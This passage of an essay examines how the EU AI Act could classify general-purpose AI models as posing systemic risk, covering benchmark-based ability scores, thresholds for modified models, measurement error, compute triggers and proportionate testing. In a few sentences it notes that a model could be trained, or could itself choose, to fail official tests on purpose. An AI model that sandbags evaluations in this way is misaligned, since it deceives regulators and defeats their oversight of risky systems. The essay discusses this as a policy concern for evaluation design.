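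Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o got 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2%, so its score is 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues use 0.99 as an example threshold, which nine of the 33 models reach. Zero is the average score of the 33 models, so the scale is norm-referenced, and a different collection of models would give different weights and a different zero.

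The formula also has a maximum score of 4.90, which a model would get by answering everything correctly. OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 3.11 in early 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its maximum. This could happen too late, because a few errors in a benchmark's answer key may keep every model below 99%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the maximum in such cases. They also recommend adding two benchmarks of longer programming and machine-learning tasks, which the example leaves out.

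Some of the example's data are wrong. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of its time, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama-2-7B, a weak model from 2023, is listed with 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the example a proof of concept with many known failures, and say a real system would need to be far more rigorous.

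They tested how stable the ranking was by removing benchmarks or adding noise. When any one benchmark was removed, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the original ranking stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. A tau of 0.91 means that about 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models switched order. That is reassuring for ranking models, but a regulator needs to know how many models crossed the threshold, which tau doesn't measure.

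To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The next stage would require 40% on GPQA-Diamond and 45% on MATH, and only models that passed would take the rest. The percentages are illustrative. The drawback is that a model that fails one cheap test avoids classification. DeepSeek-R1 got 50% on MMLU-Pro in the faulty run, so it would have avoided classification at the first stage.

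### Whether a modified model is a new one

Developers often modify existing models, and the law has to treat the result as either the same model or a new one with its own duties. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest comparing the two models' abilities in the same four ADeLe domains. They add up the absolute differences:

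d = Σ |original ability − modified ability|

Suppose further training raises a model's reasoning from 3.5 to 4.3 and its abstraction from 3.5 to 3.8, lowers its attention from 3.5 to 3.4, and doesn't affect its comprehension. The distance between the two versions is the sum of these changes, 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.2, and if it exceeds a set threshold, the modified model counts as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum to the largest single change because successive changes in the same direction add up. A regulator could then track a model that changes through many small updates.

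They set no threshold and report no results. Any threshold would have to allow for measurement error, because absolute differences can't cancel out. If each ability is measured with a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, two tests of the same model would differ by 0.45 on average.

They also describe a measure of whether two models give the same answers. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

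κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. This measure can detect a narrow change that leaves the ability profile intact, but it depends heavily on which questions the tester asks. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore prefer the ability profile, because the law is about models that perform a wide range of tasks.

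The narrow changes may matter most for safety, though. A developer could train a model on dangerous biology, or train it to stop refusing harmful requests, without changing any of the four abilities much. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, and they leave profiling those tendencies to future work.

Testing every modified model would be laborious, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider indirect measures such as the cost, compute and data used for the modification. The Commission's guidelines already use one such measure. A company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. But the effect of a given amount of compute depends on the training method, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Pacchiardi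 and colleagues propose experiments to find out which measures predict real changes in ability.

### Errors near a threshold

A measured score can be on the wrong side of a threshold by chance. Suppose each benchmark score in Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula has an independent standard error of 5 percentage points, one of the noise levels they simulated, which they consider large. The standard error of the combined score is then

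0.05 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) ≈ 0.26

Amazon's Nova Pro scored 0.74, about one standard error below the threshold of 0.99. If the error follows a bell curve and nothing else is known about the model, the chance that its true score is above the threshold is about 16%. For Mistral Large, which scored 0.94, the chance is about 42%. Other information would change these numbers. For example, the chance is lower if few comparable models reach the threshold.

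A regulator who classifies models strictly by their measured score treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. If missing a model costs M and wrongly including one costs F, it is better to include a model whenever its chance p of being above the threshold satisfies

p × M > (1 − p) × F

At p = 0.16, this holds if M is more than about 5.3 times F. A regulator who thinks a missed model is that much worse should put the practical cut-off one standard error below the legal threshold.

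Wrongly including a model costs its developer money, takes up staff time and may delay a release, which can be a heavy burden for a small company. But the developer can contest the decision, and the mistake is reversible. If a model is missed, nobody has a legal duty to test it for systemic risks, and if the developer then publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, nobody can recall it. But a model close to the threshold is usually weaker than others already in the category, so missing it may add little danger. The case for a lower cut-off is therefore strongest for openly released models, and it improves if classification brings only light duties at first.

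### A threshold that follows the frontier

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model can stop qualifying without changing. The European Commission confirms that the set of models with systemic risk may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

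They chose GPT-4o as their example of a reference model in February 2025, but wrote that by July o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. If they had used o1-preview, the nearest equivalent in their data, only two of the 33 models would have reached the threshold instead of nine. If the threshold stayed 10 points below the frontier, and the frontier rose about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, even the best model would drop out of the category after eight months.

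This makes sense if the main concern is new abilities that nobody has had time to prepare for, but less sense for a specific danger. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon can still do so two years later, when much better models exist. The danger declines only if defences improve, and they may not improve as fast as AI does. A second, fixed threshold based on what a model can do would cover this case.

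A fixed compute threshold has the opposite fault, because more models exceed it as computing gets cheaper. Updating either kind of threshold through delegated acts is slow. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object and can extend this by another three, so an update made every six months could be out of date by the time it took effect.

### Ability scores and training compute as triggers

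Classifying a model by training compute can give the opposite result from classifying it by ability. DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter in use for each token of training data. That is a third of the Act's threshold, but its ability score in Hobbhahn and colleagues' example is 1.83, well above GPT-4o's. Llama-3.1-405B used more than ten times as much compute and scored only 0.52. Training compute doesn't reflect better data, more efficient methods, or the extra reasoning a model can do when it answers.

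The main advantage of using compute is that developers can estimate it while planning the training, so they can prepare for their duties before the model exists. Ability can only be measured once there is a model to test, which may be shortly before release or after employees have started using it. That may be too late for dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model that speeds up AI research.

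The cost of testing is a weaker reason to classify models by compute than it seems. A developer already has records of the compute it used, but it usually runs the standard benchmarks too. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest avoiding any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run. Either amount is negligible compared with the cost of training a leading model. Testing large samples of people to calibrate the scales would be expensive, but a public body could do it once for all developers.

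Ability scores are easier to manipulate than compute figures. A developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests or choose settings that hold it back. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage this, because customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor product. But a developer could report a low score to the regulator and advertise a higher one obtained with other settings. Hobbhahn and colleagues also recommend using the regulator's own score if it is much higher than the developer's under the same method. This is a stronger protection if the regulator has the staff to run the tests. Developers can also understate compute, but chips, electricity and invoices provide evidence of how much they used, and using less compute generally makes the model worse.

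Compute also offers more legal certainty. The 10²⁵ threshold stays the same until the law changes, although developers can disagree about which operations count. If an ability threshold changed every six months, a developer starting a year-long project couldn't know which rules would apply at the end. Using compute as an early warning and ability scores as a later check would combine their strengths. A high score could bring an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 under the rules, and a low score, confirmed by the regulator, could support a developer's request for an exception.

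American state laws mostly don't measure ability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is broadly similar. Revenue is easy to verify, and using it as a threshold keeps the burden off small companies. But it doesn't measure what the model can do, so a small company with an exceptionally capable model would avoid the heavier duties.

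### Whether general ability indicates danger

A classification by general ability is useful only if more able models tend to be more dangerous. There is good reason to expect this, because planning an attack takes reasoning, knowledge and persistence, which also help with harmless work. A general score can also give warning of dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

However, the general score can be badly misleading about a particular danger, as Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity showed. These duties also apply only to general-purpose models, so they don't cover a highly specialised system, such as a program that only designs proteins, no matter how dangerous its designs could be.

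The Act partly deals with this by using different evidence at different stages. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes how compute first serves as a proxy for deciding which models have systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, then lists specific capabilities and tendencies to evaluate. A general measure is much easier to defend for deciding which models to examine than for deciding whether a model is safe.

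EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, which limits how much testing a regulator can demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this requirement to AI in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*. Several of them work at the Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. An evaluation must be *suitable*, meaning that it provides enough information about the risk; *necessary*, meaning that no less burdensome evaluation would be at least as informative; and *balanced*, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

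To be suitable, an evaluation should be realistic, scientifically rigorous, sensitive to changes in performance and specific to the risk in question. A general ability score may be rigorous, and sensitive until its benchmarks saturate, but it isn't specific to any one risk, so it would be hard to justify as an assessment of the risk of cyberattacks, for example. It would be easier to justify as a proportionate, low-effort way to decide whether a model needs further evaluation.

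Mougan and colleagues use the example of a criminal who wants an AI model to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software. They compare three tests:

| Test | What it involves | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The model receives the sections of code that contain planted weaknesses | Low |
| BountyBench | The model works under conditions closer to a security expert's, on a wider range of tasks | Higher, because several systems have to work together |
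| CyberGym | The model tries to find and exploit a larger and more varied set of weaknesses | Apparently the highest |

A model that fails HonestCyberEval even with so much help is unlikely to manage a real attack. Passing it is only a weak sign of danger, because a real attacker has to find the vulnerable code first. A regulator could therefore require every developer to run this cheap test, and require the expensive ones only if the first result or other evidence suggests a higher risk. Testing would continue until the regulator was confident enough, and the precautionary principle, which is also part of EU law, favors continuing.

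How much testing is enough is still partly a matter of judgment. Mougan and colleagues say researchers don't yet have good ways to compare how informative evaluations are, or to weigh that information against the burden of testing. They ask the people who design tests to document both. They also recommend considering the model developer's size and how it releases the model, so a large company planning to publish a model's weights could reasonably face more tests than a small one offering limited access.

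Starting with cheap tests works only if models fail them because they lack the ability being tested. DeepSeek-R1 failed a simple test because of a technical fault, and a model that recognises a test could fail it on purpose. Before a regulator excuses a model from further testing, someone should check a sample of its failures to see whether it ran out of tokens, refused to answer or did badly on items that much weaker models pass.
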